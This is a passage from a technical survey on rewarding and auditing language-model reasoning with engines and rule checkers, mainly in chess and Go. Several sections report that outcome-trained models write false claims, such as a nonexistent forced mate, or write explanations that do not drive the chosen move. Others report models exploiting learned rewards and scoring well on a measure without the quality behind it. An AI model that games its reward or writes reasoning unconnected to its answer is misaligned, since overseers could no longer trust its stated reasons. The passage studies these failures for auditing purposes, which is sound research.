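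A drawback of supervised fine-tuning is that it gives the model less freedom in how it reasons. Outcome-only training rewards any trace that ends in a good move, but supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards the wording of the example even when another way of reasoning would work as well. The fixed format that Kim and colleagues use restricts the trace further. The restriction can also last into reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues kept a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model because they wanted C1's answers to stay short. C1 averages 178 tokens per puzzle, compared with 6,418 for Gemini 3 Flash. Nobody has tested whether longer reasoning would help C1 with expert puzzles.

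Best-line text avoids much of this drawback. It shows the model what follows from a move and how good the result is without prescribing any wording, so reinforcement learning can still shape how the model reasons.

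## Rewarding individual claims in the reasoning

Outcome-only training can give a model the full reward for a checkmate even if its reasoning put the enemy king on the wrong square. In May 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed a remedy called *verifiable process supervision* (VPS). It keeps the graded reward for the move and adds a second reward for claims in the reasoning trace that a program can check.

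### From trace to reward

Kim and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on traces generated from 10,000 positions in Lichess's database, to teach it the fixed format that makes claims easy to extract. Each trace goes through Stockfish's top three moves, then names the best one. For each move, it gives the advantage in pawns, the win rate, the likely continuation, and whether the move is a capture, check or mate. These examples teach the format but not much chess. After this stage, the two main models find the best move in about 21% of test positions.

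GRPO training then runs for 300 steps on positions from 50,000 puzzles, with eight answers per position. Text patterns locate the claims in each answer, and a program compares them with stored Stockfish output. It scores seven things:

- the win rate, by its distance from the engine's figure
- the advantage in pawns, in the same way
- the line of play, where the four moves after the one under discussion are worth 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and credit stops at the first mismatch
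- captures, where the model has to name the right type of piece and the right square
- checks, which are right or wrong
- forced mates, with partial credit if the number of moves is nearly right
- consistency, meaning that the final move is the one to which the trace itself gives the highest win rate

For a number that is off by $d$, the reward is

$$r(d) = \begin{cases} 1 & d \le \delta \\ 1 - \dfrac{d-\delta}{\Delta-\delta} & \delta < d \le \Delta \\ 0 & d > \Delta. \end{cases}$$

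For win rates, $\delta$ is 0.1 and $\Delta$ is 10 percentage points. For the advantage, they are 0.1 and 3 pawns, and a claim that the wrong side is ahead earns 0. Errors within $\delta$ get full credit so that fluctuations in the engine's score don't lower the reward. A missing claim earns 0, while a type of claim that doesn't apply to the position drops out of the average.

The total reward for an answer is

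$$R = R_{\text{form}} + R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k r_k,$$

where $R_{\text{form}}$ rewards the correct output format, $R_{\text{acc}}$ is the win rate after the chosen move on a scale from 0 to 1, the weights $w_k$ add up to 1, and $\lambda$ is 1. The extra term matters most when all eight answers choose the same move. Outcome-only training then learns nothing about chess from the group, but VPS still favours the answers with more accurate claims.

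The move reward comes from the large ChessBench surrogate, while the claim rewards come from Stockfish. If the two rank different moves first, a model that correctly states Stockfish's win rates and plays the move with the highest win rate loses some of its move reward.

### A worked example

Suppose a trace recommends the move Nxe5, which doesn't lead to a forced mate. The program would score it like this:

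| Claim | Computed fact | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The win rate is 62% | 58% | 0.61 |
| The advantage is 1.33 pawns | 0.88 pawns | 0.88 |
| Nxe5 captures a bishop on e5 | It captures a pawn | 0 |
| Nxe5 does not give check | Correct | 1 |
| A four-move continuation | The first two moves match | 0.70 |
| The final move has the highest stated win rate | Correct | 1 |

The win-rate claim is off by 4 points, so it earns $1 - 3.9/9.9 \approx 0.61$. With equal weights, the six rewards average 0.70. If the surrogate also estimates the win rate at 58%, the answer earns 1.28 plus the format reward. Correcting the capture would add a sixth, or about 0.17, the same gain as finding a move with a win rate 17 points higher.

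The first two rows are one claim, because the Lichess formula converts 1.33 pawns into 62%, so the same misjudgement counts twice, with a stricter tolerance in the first row. GRPO still makes the false statement about the bishop more likely whenever this answer scores above its group's average. Training discourages such errors only because, over many groups, answers without them tend to score higher.

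### Weights that follow the weakest skill

Equal weights have a drawback, which is that a model soon masters the easy claims and has little left to gain from them. Kim and colleagues therefore keep a running average $\mu_k$ of the reward for each type of claim and set the weights by

$$w_k \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{1-\mu_k}{T}\right),$$

with a minimum weight so that no skill drops out entirely. $T$ is a temperature, and a lower value concentrates the weight on the weakest skills. Suppose the running averages are 1 for checks, 0.97 for consistency, 0.5 for captures, 0.3 for both numerical claims and 0.05 for lines of play. With $T = 1$, the line of play gets a weight of 0.25 and checks get 0.10, and the reward in the example falls from 0.70 to 0.66.

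This adjustment is fairly gentle, because at that temperature the weakest possible skill can weigh at most 2.7 times as much as a perfect one. The reported weight for checks fell to the minimum of 0.05 within 20 steps, but the formula can't give a weight below 0.058 with seven skills and $T = 1$. That run may have used a variant Kim and colleagues also describe, which lowers the temperature when skills are uneven.

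Adaptive weights made little difference for models that started from 10,000 example traces, but they reduced the win-rate error from 22.0 to 18.7 points for models that started from a million.

### Results for the two main models

Kim and colleagues compared VPS with outcome-only training from the same fine-tuned starting point. Their main models were Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1.

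| Model and training | Best move found | Win-rate error | Consistency | Captures correct | Engine's top moves discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fine-tuning only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 0.961 | 39.9% | 20.7% |
| Qwen, outcome-only | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 0.721 | 21.5% | 30.2% |
| Qwen, VPS | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 0.978 | 61.5% | 44.1% |
| Llama, fine-tuning only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 0.978 | 46.3% | 22.6% |
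| Llama, outcome-only | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 0.312 | 12.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama, VPS | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 0.985 | 52.3% | 50.8% |

Models trained with VPS find about as many best moves as models trained only on outcomes, and the differences of 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points are well within chance for a test set built from 1,000 puzzles. The reasoning traces differ much more. In one example, the outcome-only model picks a checking move, and its trace lists a forced mate in ten with a win rate above 99.99%, although no such mate exists. The trace then has nearly identical descriptions of the other candidate moves.

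The extra checking adds little time to training. A step took about 630 seconds on four H100 GPUs, compared with 610 for outcome-only training, a difference of an hour and 40 minutes over 300 steps. These figures exclude the time Stockfish needed to analyse the positions beforehand. Because the program relies on this stored analysis, it can check win rates and lines only for moves the engine has already scored.

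### How much did the reasoning really deteriorate?

The win-rate error counts both inaccurate and missing win rates. When a trace gives no win rate for a move the engine has scored, Kim and colleagues assign the maximum error of 100 points. After outcome-only training, a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, had an error of exactly 100 points and a consistency of 0, which means it had stopped giving usable win rates.

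Omitted win rates could also explain the whole rise in the larger models' error. If the remaining win rates were as accurate as before, Qwen3-8B would have to omit about 21% of them for its error to rise from 31.0 to 45.2 points, and the Llama model would have to omit about 59%. Checking how many they did omit would require the individual traces, not just the averages. Kim and colleagues describe nearly 70% of the Llama model's final moves as contradicting its own win rates. But judging by Qwen3-4B, a trace with no win rates also fails the consistency test, so many of those traces may contain no contradiction.

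When a model stops writing numbers it isn't rewarded for, readers have fewer claims to inspect, but the model hasn't necessarily become worse at judging positions. Some results also improved under outcome-only training. Qwen3-8B discussed more of the engine's top moves than before, and its score for recognising checks rose from 65% to 94%.

### How much did VPS improve it?

The consistency figures are the weakest evidence for VPS, because consistency is one of the seven things it rewards. Both models also scored above 0.96 before reinforcement learning, so VPS maintained the consistency that fine-tuning had already produced. A trace that discusses only one move is automatically consistent, but the VPS models discussed three to five different moves per position.

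A win-rate error of 22 points is still large. If the engine gives a move a 60% win rate, a model with that error would claim 38% or 82%. The error is also more than twice the distance at which the reward reaches zero, so a model that reduces its error from 40 points to 15 earns no additional reward. A wider band, or one that narrowed during training, would reward that improvement. Missing claims may account for part of the 22 points too.

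The score for checks reached at least 98.8% in both models, but this was probably the easiest skill to learn, since the notation in the prompt's list of legal moves marks each check. Kim and colleagues also compute this score only over moves that do give check, so a model that labelled every move a check would get 100%. The training reward, unlike the test score, penalises false claims of check. Captures are better evidence because the notation gives the square but not the captured piece, so the model has to identify the piece itself. Accuracy on captures rose well above its post-fine-tuning level.

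The reward for lines of play barely improved, staying below 0.05 throughout training, yet the VPS models' lines overlap with the engine's by 36% to 38%. The most likely explanation is that the overlap score counts the move under discussion, which the trace matches just by naming it.

The remaining gain is in the share of the engine's top moves that the traces discuss, which was 12 to 14 percentage points higher than under outcome-only training. This gain is convincing because VPS has no separate reward for it.

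### Does the model use what it writes?

Kim and colleagues also edited the traces and checked whether the final move changed. When they altered the order of the stated win rates, the VPS model changed its move in 93.6% of positions and the outcome-only model in 41.5%. When they replaced the move named in the conclusion, the figures were 83.6% and 57.8%.

So the VPS model's final move does depend on the numbers in its trace. The consistency reward trains nearly this behavior directly, since it rewards the model for playing the move with the highest stated win rate. The test doesn't show where the numbers come from. The model could choose a move early and then give it the highest win rate, and editing that number would still change the answer. Part of the gap may also arise because the outcome-only model tends to omit win rates or give nearly the same one for every move, which leaves little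 to edit.

In a related test, they removed parts of the prompt. Their own figures show that VPS lost more accuracy than outcome-only training, although they report that it lost less. With a prompt that allows free-form reasoning, VPS fell from 54.2% to 49.4% (4.8 points), while outcome-only training fell from 51.8% to 47.7% (4.1 points). VPS remained more accurate with every prompt.

### Language models as judges

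Kim and colleagues compared VPS with outcome-only training that skips the fine-tuning stage. A model trained without that stage never learns the fixed format, so its win-rate error and consistency can't be measured. They instead had GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rate the traces from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. At matched move accuracy, VPS averaged 3.42 for Qwen and 3.27 for Llama, compared with 2.58 and 2.27 for outcome-only training.

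These ratings are weak evidence of whether the claims were true. The judge is instructed not to assess numerical accuracy when rating relevance and completeness, and the instructions for clarity favour traces that cite specific lines, centipawns and win rates, which the fixed format contains. A model fine-tuned without claim rewards might score nearly as well, but the comparison doesn't include one.

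To check the judges, one person rated 50 traces on the same scales. The rank correlation with Claude's ratings was 0.89 for relevance, 0.83 for clarity, 0.81 for fluency and 0.69 for completeness. Kim and colleagues chose the 50 traces to cover the full range of scores, which tends to raise correlations. With only one annotator, they also couldn't measure how much people would disagree. The result supports using Claude in place of a person to apply those instructions.

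Another baseline took its reward from GPT-4o-mini, which rated each trace on the four scales during training, and training took about 25% longer. The resulting traces averaged 2.25 from GPT-4o and 2.65 from Gemini, while VPS traces got 3.42 and 3.50. Outcome-only training without fine-tuning had scored 2.71 from both judges, so GPT-4o-mini's rewards seem to have made the traces slightly worse on the qualities they were meant to improve. Kim and colleagues observed that the model trained this way often thought out loud and questioned itself, and they suspect that GPT-4o-mini mistook this style for careful reasoning. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise describes learned step-level rewards in general as prone to bias, poor calibration and exploitation by the model being trained. But GPT-4o-mini is a small, old judge, and a stronger one with access to the engine's analysis might have done much better.

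### Is outcome-only training always bad for reasoning?

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. The claims here are the individual calculations, and the program also checks whether the final answer agrees with the reasoning. The model was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has had no training as a reasoning model.

| Training | Answers correct | Calculations correct | Answer matches reasoning |
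|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 52.8% | 66.9% | 85.1% |
| Outcome-only | 72.1% | 61.8% | 73.1% |
| VPS | 72.2% | 97.4% | 95.8% |

As in chess, accuracy is equal and reasoning is much better under VPS. The effect on calculations is also easier to interpret than in chess, because a small model can work out a sum in its trace but can't run Stockfish's search. A chess model that writes "58%" is guessing, and rewarding the guess trains it to estimate better but doesn't give it a way to calculate the number.

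They also tried each claim reward by itself on the reasoning version of the same model. Rewarding only agreement between the answer and the reasoning raised the share of correct calculations from 64% to 86%, even though the calculations were not rewarded directly.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested outcome-only training on 40 puzzle-like tasks with Qwen2.5-3B. They cut each trace off at successive points, made the model answer, and compared its confidence in its final answer with its confidence after the full trace. If the difference was small throughout, the trace hardly mattered. By this measure, training made the trace less important in 19 of the 40 tasks. It reliably made the trace more important only in tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. The chess models gained about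 32 points over fine-tuning and the GSM8K model gained 19, so both fall in the range where Yu and colleagues found that reasoning tended to deteriorate.

The two papers differ on fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a small number of good example traces before reinforcement learning was enough to make the reasoning matter more, and that it kept improving with only the outcome reward. In chess, the traces deteriorated despite 10,000 examples. The difference may come from what the examples contained. A worked solution to a puzzle helps the model reach the answer, so outcome-only training would tend to preserve it, whereas the model's guessed win rate does little to help it find the move.

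Kim and colleagues see a different sign of shortcuts in a 4-billion-parameter model trained without the format. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model was right in 86% of traces of 256 to 512 tokens but only 27% of those longer than 1,024. They interpret the long traces as confusion. Difficulty could also produce this pattern. A mate in one, for example, needs only a short trace because the list of legal moves marks it with a hash sign.

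### Rules and labels in place of an engine

Medicine offers a test of claim rewards without any engine. Reviewers of clinical trials rate each trial's *risk of bias*, the danger that flaws in its design distorted the results, by answering a fixed series of questions. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to give these answers one by one and then a rating. For randomisation, the rules run as follows:

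1. If the trial doesn't report how it randomised patients, the risk is moderate.
2. If the method wasn't random, the risk is high.
3. If someone could have predicted the sequence, the risk is moderate.
4. If the groups probably differed at the start, the risk is high.
5. Otherwise, the risk is low.

The model earns a reward at each step for asking the right question and giving the right answer, and another for the final rating. On the main test set, accuracy was 81.5% with the final-rating reward alone and 87.9% with the step rewards added. The gains were smaller on two other test sets, at 2.1 and 3.9 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from checking the answers, since accuracy was 83.1% when the program rewarded only the right sequence of questions.

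In the checks that Pronesti and colleagues call deterministic, only the comparison with the reference answers is deterministic. A program can derive the rating from the answers, but it can't read a trial report and decide whether the sequence was predictable. The reference answers came from Llama 3.1 405B, which was given the correct rating and had to justify it. Two students checked 20 of these cases and found 96.7% of the answers correct. This is encouraging, but a model that knows the rating may choose answers that lead to it. In chess, the rules and the engine provide the corresponding facts.

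After training, the model's rating followed from its own answers in 89.5% of cases, compared with 50.7% for Llama 3.1 405B when it had to produce the steps itself. However, the paper's figures aren't fully consistent. By its formula, 75.0% of cases were both coherent and correct, which would limit total accuracy to 85.5%, but the paper reports 87.9% on the same test set.

Rewards for individual claims can't replace the outcome reward. Without it, the medical model's accuracy fell to 40.2%, even with every step reward in place. The step rewards end with the last question, so the model then gets no reward for drawing the right conclusion from the answers.

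### Adding rewards or requiring everything

Both projects add the claim rewards to the outcome reward, so an answer with a bad move and accurate claims still earns something. *PRIME* (2026), which covers mathematics and engineering problems, is stricter and multiplies the two. An answer earns 1 if a verifier judges both the result and the derivation correct, and 0 otherwise. Lucky guesses therefore earn nothing, but, as with a best-move reward, there can be many groups in which every answer earns 0. Under this rule, the chess example above would earn 0 because it misidentifies one pawn.

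### Which domains allow it

A program can reward a claim in the model's reasoning if it can compute the relevant fact from the state, the claim is in a format it can find, and the computation takes little enough compute to run for every training example. Board games, arithmetic, and many logic puzzles meet all three conditions, though most training on logic puzzles evaluates only the model's actions.

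*Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three such puzzles, using solvers that score every action but not the reasoning. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, the solver searches for the shortest solutions. In Sudoku, the solver has the solution and identifies which cells the current numbers already determine. In Minesweeper, the solver counts the possible layouts to calculate the probability that a square hides a mine. An action earns 1 if the solver would also choose it, 0 if it is merely legal, and −1 if it is illegal or, in Sudoku, wrong. The trained model solved 28% of Sokoban puzzles, 81% of Sudokus and 33% of Minesweeper boards. With outcome-only training, it solved 12%, 29% and 4%, although the two methods used different amounts of computation.

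The same solvers could check claims in a reasoning trace, though nobody seems to have tried this. If a model estimates the risk of a mine at 30% and the solver's count of possible layouts gives 25%, a tolerance band could be used to grade the error, as it is for win rates in chess. This would be more useful than in chess because the model can sometimes work out the correct risk by counting the layouts itself.

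*GRPO-VPS* also uses the term "verifiable process supervision", but for a different method. It measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer at successive points in its reasoning. This shows whether a step brought the model closer to the answer, but not whether the step is true.

In medicine, law or engineering, rules often determine which conclusion follows from certain findings, but making those findings takes judgement. A program can then check the step from findings to conclusion, but checking the findings requires labels. Even in chess, the seven rewards cover only what the format requires, so a trace can earn all of them and still give a false reason for the move, such as a plan that the position doesn't allow.

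## Auditing reasoning with an engine

Someone who has to judge a model they didn't train usually has only its answer and a page of free text, without the fixed format that lets a program find each claim. They can ask whether the answer is good, whether the claims are true, whether the answer follows from the claims, and whether the reasoning produced the answer. A trace can pass on one of these and fail on another, as in these four for the rook ending:

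| Trace | Good move? | True claims? | Does the move follow? | Did the reasoning produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Re8 captures a knight and gives mate. I play Re8." | Yes | No | Yes | Needs a test |
| "Re7 attacks the pawn on f7. I play Re7." | No | Yes | Loosely | Needs a test |
| "Re8 is mate. h3 keeps the game level. I play h3." | No | Yes | No | Needs a test |
| "Nothing can capture or block a rook on e8, so Re8 is mate. I play Re8." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

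The last trace comes from an imaginary model that picked Re8 because the prompt's list of legal moves contained "Re8#", and then wrote a correct explanation.

An engine can check whether the model's move is good, within the error of its search. With the rules of chess, it can also check most factual claims in the reasoning trace. A parser (a program that extracts structured information from text) can sometimes check whether the move follows from the reasoning. If the trace gives each candidate move a win rate, the parser can check whether the model played the candidate with the highest. But if the stated reason is that a move attacks f7, someone has to judge whether that supports playing it.

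None of these tools would catch the last trace, because a model that really worked out the mate might write the same words. The auditor has to change the prompt or the written reasoning and see whether the move changes. Here it would be enough to list the move as "e1e8", without the hash sign that marks checkmate. Bad reasoning can pass this kind of test, which checks only whether the reasoning produced the move. For example, if the model stops playing Re7 once the sentence about f7 is removed, that sentence produced the blunder.

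### An audit in six steps

1. Choose the positions before seeing any answers. Include ordinary positions as well as puzzles, and keep the traces that end in bad moves.
2. Have a language model turn each trace into claims that a program can check, and record which position each claim refers to. Don't show it the engine's analysis, because it might correct the claims it is supposed to copy.
3. Check pieces, attacks and legal moves against the rules, and values against an engine. Put claims about plans in a separate category, neither true nor false.
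4. Count what the trace leaves out, and report this separately from what it gets wrong.
5. Score a simple baseline in the same way.
6. Keep the audit's measures out of the training reward.

For a rate near 50%, a sample of 400 positions gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. Collecting ten claims from each trace narrows the margin less than ten times as many independent claims would, because claims in the same trace tend to be right or wrong together.

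Extracting the moves a model considered from its reasoning trace is the step most likely to go wrong unnoticed. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to convert traces from a board game into trees of the moves considered. A person transcribed 140 of the traces by hand. GPT-5's tree matched the person's exactly for 75% of these, and the typical mismatch was a single move. GPT-5 found 97% of the moves at the first level of the tree but only 84% at the fourth, so long lines need more careful checking. A simple pattern-matching program did much worse because it also counted coordinates that described pieces already on the board. It picked up 18.1 coordinates per trace, while the person found 6.3 considered moves.

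Omissions need their own count. The Re7 trace contains one claim, which is correct, so it would score 100% for truth even though it omits Black's check on b1, which forces mate. A program can catch such omissions by computing the engine's best reply to the recommended move and searching the trace for it.

A baseline shows how much of a score a model can get without analyzing the position. Only one of the twenty legal moves in the rook ending gives check, so a model that always answers "no check" is right 95% of the time.

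The last step matters because a model can learn to score well on a measure without acquiring the quality it is meant to indicate. A high consistency score is weak evidence of that quality if the model's reward included consistency, as in VPS. An outside auditor can ask the developer which kinds of claims the training rewarded, then use a different engine to test other kinds, such as claims about pins and undefended pieces.

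### Full games test only the moves

The best-known game benchmarks measure whether a model's moves are good. Liu and colleagues had 13 models play more than 800 games of chess. None beat Maia-1100, a chess program that plays at about the level of an average human, and a few did worse than a program that picks legal moves at random. Those few mostly forfeited because they failed to produce a legal move, so a low rating can reflect trouble following instructions as well as weak chess. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested over 50 models and rated OpenAI's o3, at low reasoning effort, at only 758 Elo against engines.

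Kaggle's Game Arena, run with Google DeepMind, ranks models by their games against one another. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google promised over a hundred matches between every pair. Chessdom quotes the organisers as putting the number at 40 or more per pair for the first chess ranking. Models in that ranking received only text and had no tools and no check on whether their moves were legal. o3 won the exhibition tournament held alongside it. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess leaderboard, and the platform was adding poker and the bluffing game Werewolf.

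Models have become much better at chess since the 2025 results. Bhaskar and colleagues rated both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol above 2000, while Maia-1100 is rated about 1600 on Lichess. The two rating scales may not match exactly, but the mismatch is too small to explain a gap of more than 400 points. The best general models now seem to play at the level of strong club players, far below the strongest engines, such as Stockfish.

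When Liu and colleagues didn't let the models write anything before the move, nearly all the models played poorly. Reasoning therefore helps these models on average, though a particular trace may not have influenced the move that followed it.

### Checking chess commentary

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, studied short comments on given chess moves. Five players, with an average Chess.com rating of 1776, each rated 250 comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages were:

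| Source of the comment | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| People on a chess forum | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, given an engine's evaluation | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o, given the evaluation and relevant concepts | 0.60 | 0.91 |

The concepts, such as king safety or passed pawns, were those the move had changed most, according to Leela's network. The prompt also listed every attack on an enemy piece. With this help, GPT-4o mentioned illegal moves or non-existent pieces in 20% of comments, down from 46%. The share of comments that misjudged the move or position stayed at about a third.

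GPT-4o's comments were far more fluent than those of the people on the forum but much less often correct, so an audit needs a separate score for correctness. GCC-Eval, the automatic evaluation that Kim, Goh and colleagues built, doesn't have one. It uses a language model to rate a comment's relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, with an engine's evaluation to help with the first two. Its ratings had correlations of 0.40 to 0.56 with the human ones, while older measures, which count words shared with a reference comment, had negative correlations. But the players agreed with one another much more about correctness, which GCC-Eval leaves out, than about the other four qualities (a kappa of 0.54, compared with 0.18 to 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement).

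GCC-Eval may also favour text written by models. It gave GPT-4o's comments 0.79 for relevance and the forum comments 0.51, whereas the players had given them 0.49 and 0.52, though the two comparisons may not have used the same moves. Kim, Goh and colleagues suggest training commentary models on GCC-Eval. That would reward fluent, relevant falsehoods and leave GCC-Eval of little use for auditing the resulting models. The claim-by-claim lookups of Hebbar and colleagues would still work for that audit, at least for claims simple enough to look up.

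### Checking terms in Go

In Go, a move gives *atari* if it leaves an enemy group with only one free adjacent point, so that the player can capture the group on their next turn. A move is *sente* if the opponent has to answer it nearby. A program can detect atari from the rules alone, but whether the opponent has to answer depends on how much moves elsewhere on the board are worth.

Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ only in where one stone sits. The same move gives atari in just one position of each pair, and KataGo's average win rate for the move is 48.0% when it gives atari and 4.6% when it doesn't. They also built 500 positions containing an atari that the opponent can safely ignore. They tested the Go model LoGos after fine-tuning it further on terms, win rates and commentary.

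LoGos gave the move the same label in 84% of the pairs, although the label should change in all of them. It labelled both positions correctly in only 14.6% of the pairs. This would be hard to see from accuracy on individual positions, since always answering "atari" gets half of them right.

The model's predicted win rates were harder to test because they clustered near 0% and 100%. Chen, Deng and Paullada compared two moves only if the model put one above 50% and the other below. In the positions without atari, this left 8.7% of the comparisons, and the model preferred the better move in 19.5% of those. It favoured the bad move 90.8% of the time when it had wrongly called that move atari and 50.0% when it hadn't, though the second figure comes from only about 22 cases.

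The model seems to overvalue anything it takes for a threat. However, Chen, Deng and Paullada point out that they found only an association in a single model, and that the label may not have caused the preference. They prompted the model directly for labels and win rates, so the results don't show how often its written explanations misuse the terms.

### Scoring where the search goes

In a life-and-death problem in Go, the player must find the move that kills or saves a group. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 600 of these problems, with and without a list of four candidate moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro converted each reasoning trace into a search tree, and on 300 sampled problems its trees agreed with two human experts 93–98% of the time.

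| Problems solved | Easy, four options | Easy, no options | Hard, four options | Hard, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 65% | 33% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52% | 28% | 34% | 4% |
| Tree search without a network | 33% | 5% | 22% | 1% |
| KataGo | 97% | 49% | 58% | 42% |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so 33% or 34% on hard problems shows very little skill. Bai and colleagues describe even the best language models as far behind KataGo, but Gemini beat KataGo on the easy problems when no options were given. KataGo's 49% is surprisingly low for a superhuman engine, perhaps because it preferred a bigger move elsewhere on the board, which the answer key would count as wrong.

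The main contribution is a score for how well the trace directs its search:

$$\text{SearchE} = 100\,[\,0.5(1-W) + 0.3F + 0.2(1-R)\,].$$

Here $W$ is the share of the search spent on wrong candidates, $F$ measures whether the correct move comes first in the trace, and $R$ is higher the later that move appears among the candidates. A trace that starts with the correct move ($F=1$, $R=0$) but spends half its search on wrong candidates ($W=0.5$) scores 75.

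Bai and colleagues found that this score tracks accuracy more closely than a measure based on the number of tokens. Some of this relationship is expected, because the score depends on the correct answer and a model usually writes more about the move it chooses. The score also doesn't measure whether the analysis is sound, so a trace devoted entirely to the correct first move could score 100 even if the replies that follow are illegal. For closed models, the trees are built from summaries of the reasoning, which may leave out most of the rejected moves.

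### Does the explanation point to the move?

If an explanation supports a move, a reader should be able to work out the move even when the text doesn't name it. Parfenova (2026) tested this in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* with GPT-4.1-mini on 200 endgame puzzles. A program removed explicit mentions of moves from each explanation, and a second model guessed the move from the position and the remaining text.

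When GPT-4.1-mini also did the guessing, it recovered its own move 38–40% of the time and the correct move 6–9% of the time, so the explanations fitted the moves it had chosen, most of which were wrong. Other models recovered far fewer moves. In a control on 50 puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B guessed the chosen move in 4.7% of cases from the position alone, 7.3% with the blacked-out explanation, and 68.0% with the full text. The difference between the first two figures could be chance, and nearly all the useful information was in the name of the move.

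Blacking out squares and moves can also remove legitimate reasons, so the test probably underrates the explanations. GPT-4.1-mini was weak at chess, playing legal moves only about half the time, and a stronger player might explain its moves better. The test measures whether the text fits the move, so it can't detect when the model wrote a good explanation after it had already chosen the move.

### Did the reasoning produce the move?

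*LIFT* (2025), which concerns general reasoning and not games, gives a definition that an auditor can compute. Replace one step of the trace, then measure how far the log-probability of the original answer falls:

$$\text{faithfulness}(r_i) = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)}),$$

where $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer, $r$ the trace and $r^{(i)}$ the trace with step $i$ changed. If the probability of Re8 falls from 90% to 30%, the score is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. If it falls to 88%, the score is about 0.02, and the step hardly mattered.

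Chen, Li and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind in a game. They used four-in-a-row, played on a board of four rows and nine columns where pieces can go on any empty square, because models have probably seen much less of it than of chess. For three models, they deleted parts of each trace, gave the rest back to the model, and had it choose a move without reasoning further.

| What they removed | Moves that changed, by model |
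|---|---|
| The final decision | 0–2.1% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The final decision and the longest analysis of a rejected move | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| As in the second row, but with paragraphs about only the model's own next move put back | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |

The analysis of the chosen move clearly influences the decision, at least in many positions. Chen, Li and colleagues also conclude that deeper lookahead hardly matters, since the models mostly returned to their original moves when only the paragraphs about the next move were put back. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a paragraph such as "so this square looks strong" mentions only the next move but may state a verdict that came from the lookahead. Once that verdict is in the text, the model no longer needs the lookahead.

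A separate analysis supports their conclusion better. They tried to predict each model's move from its search tree, using a formula that scores a position by its patterns of pieces. For all 13 models with enough data, scoring only the position right after each candidate move predicted the model's choice better than passing scores back from deeper in the tree, as an engine does. A model that used its lookahead well should have shown the opposite pattern.

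Edits also have side effects. When Parfenova gave Qwen2.5-32B explanations taken from other puzzles, the share of puzzles with the correct move in its top three fell for two of the three prompt styles, from 42% to 26% and from 40% to 22%. If irrelevant text can do that, a changed move after an edit doesn't prove that the model was using the part that changed. For a similar reason, *The Weight of Silence* applies six different interventions to a chess model that reasons in hidden vectors instead of words, since the effect of any single intervention on those vectors might come from the damage it does.

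*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) compares two kinds of edits to reasoning traces in an arithmetic task. One changes an intermediate value, and a program computes the new correct answer. The other is a placebo that changes the wording but not the meaning, so the answer should stay the same. The protocol covers all traces, including those with wrong answers. For chess, an auditor could swap the win rates that a trace gives for Re8 and h3, and in a second copy replace "50%" with "even chances". If the swap changes the model's move in 60% of traces and the rewording changes it in 15%, the win rates account for only about 45 percentage points. The test would still count a model as unfaithful if it found the mate on the board and ignored the false win rate, although it reasoned well.

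All these edits require access to the full trace. Of the 27 models in the four-in-a-row tournament, 13 return only a summary, so an outsider can't edit their reasoning. An outsider can still edit the prompt, for example by moving Black's pawn from g7 to g6, so that the king can escape to g7 and Re8 is only a check. If the model still answers that Re8 is mate, it isn't using the position in the prompt. A correct change in the answer shows that it is, but the written reasoning may not have contributed to that change.

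## Using simulators from physics, biology and engineering

Outside games, whoever builds the reward must also supply the goal or question. A simulated pulley, rocket or cell may also differ from the real one, whereas a chess program follows the exact rules of the game. When the simulation is wrong, a language model can earn full reward for a false answer.

### One mechanics problem

A 3-kilogram block, A, lies on a frictionless table. A light string runs from A over a light pulley at the table's edge to a hanging 2-kilogram block, B. Someone lets go of A. How fast is it moving half a second later?

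B's weight is 2 × 9.8 = 19.6 newtons, and it accelerates both blocks, which together have a mass of 5 kilograms. The acceleration is therefore 19.6/5 = 3.92 m/s², and the speed after half a second is 1.96 m/s. The tension in the string accelerates only A, so it is 3 × 3.92 = 11.76 newtons.

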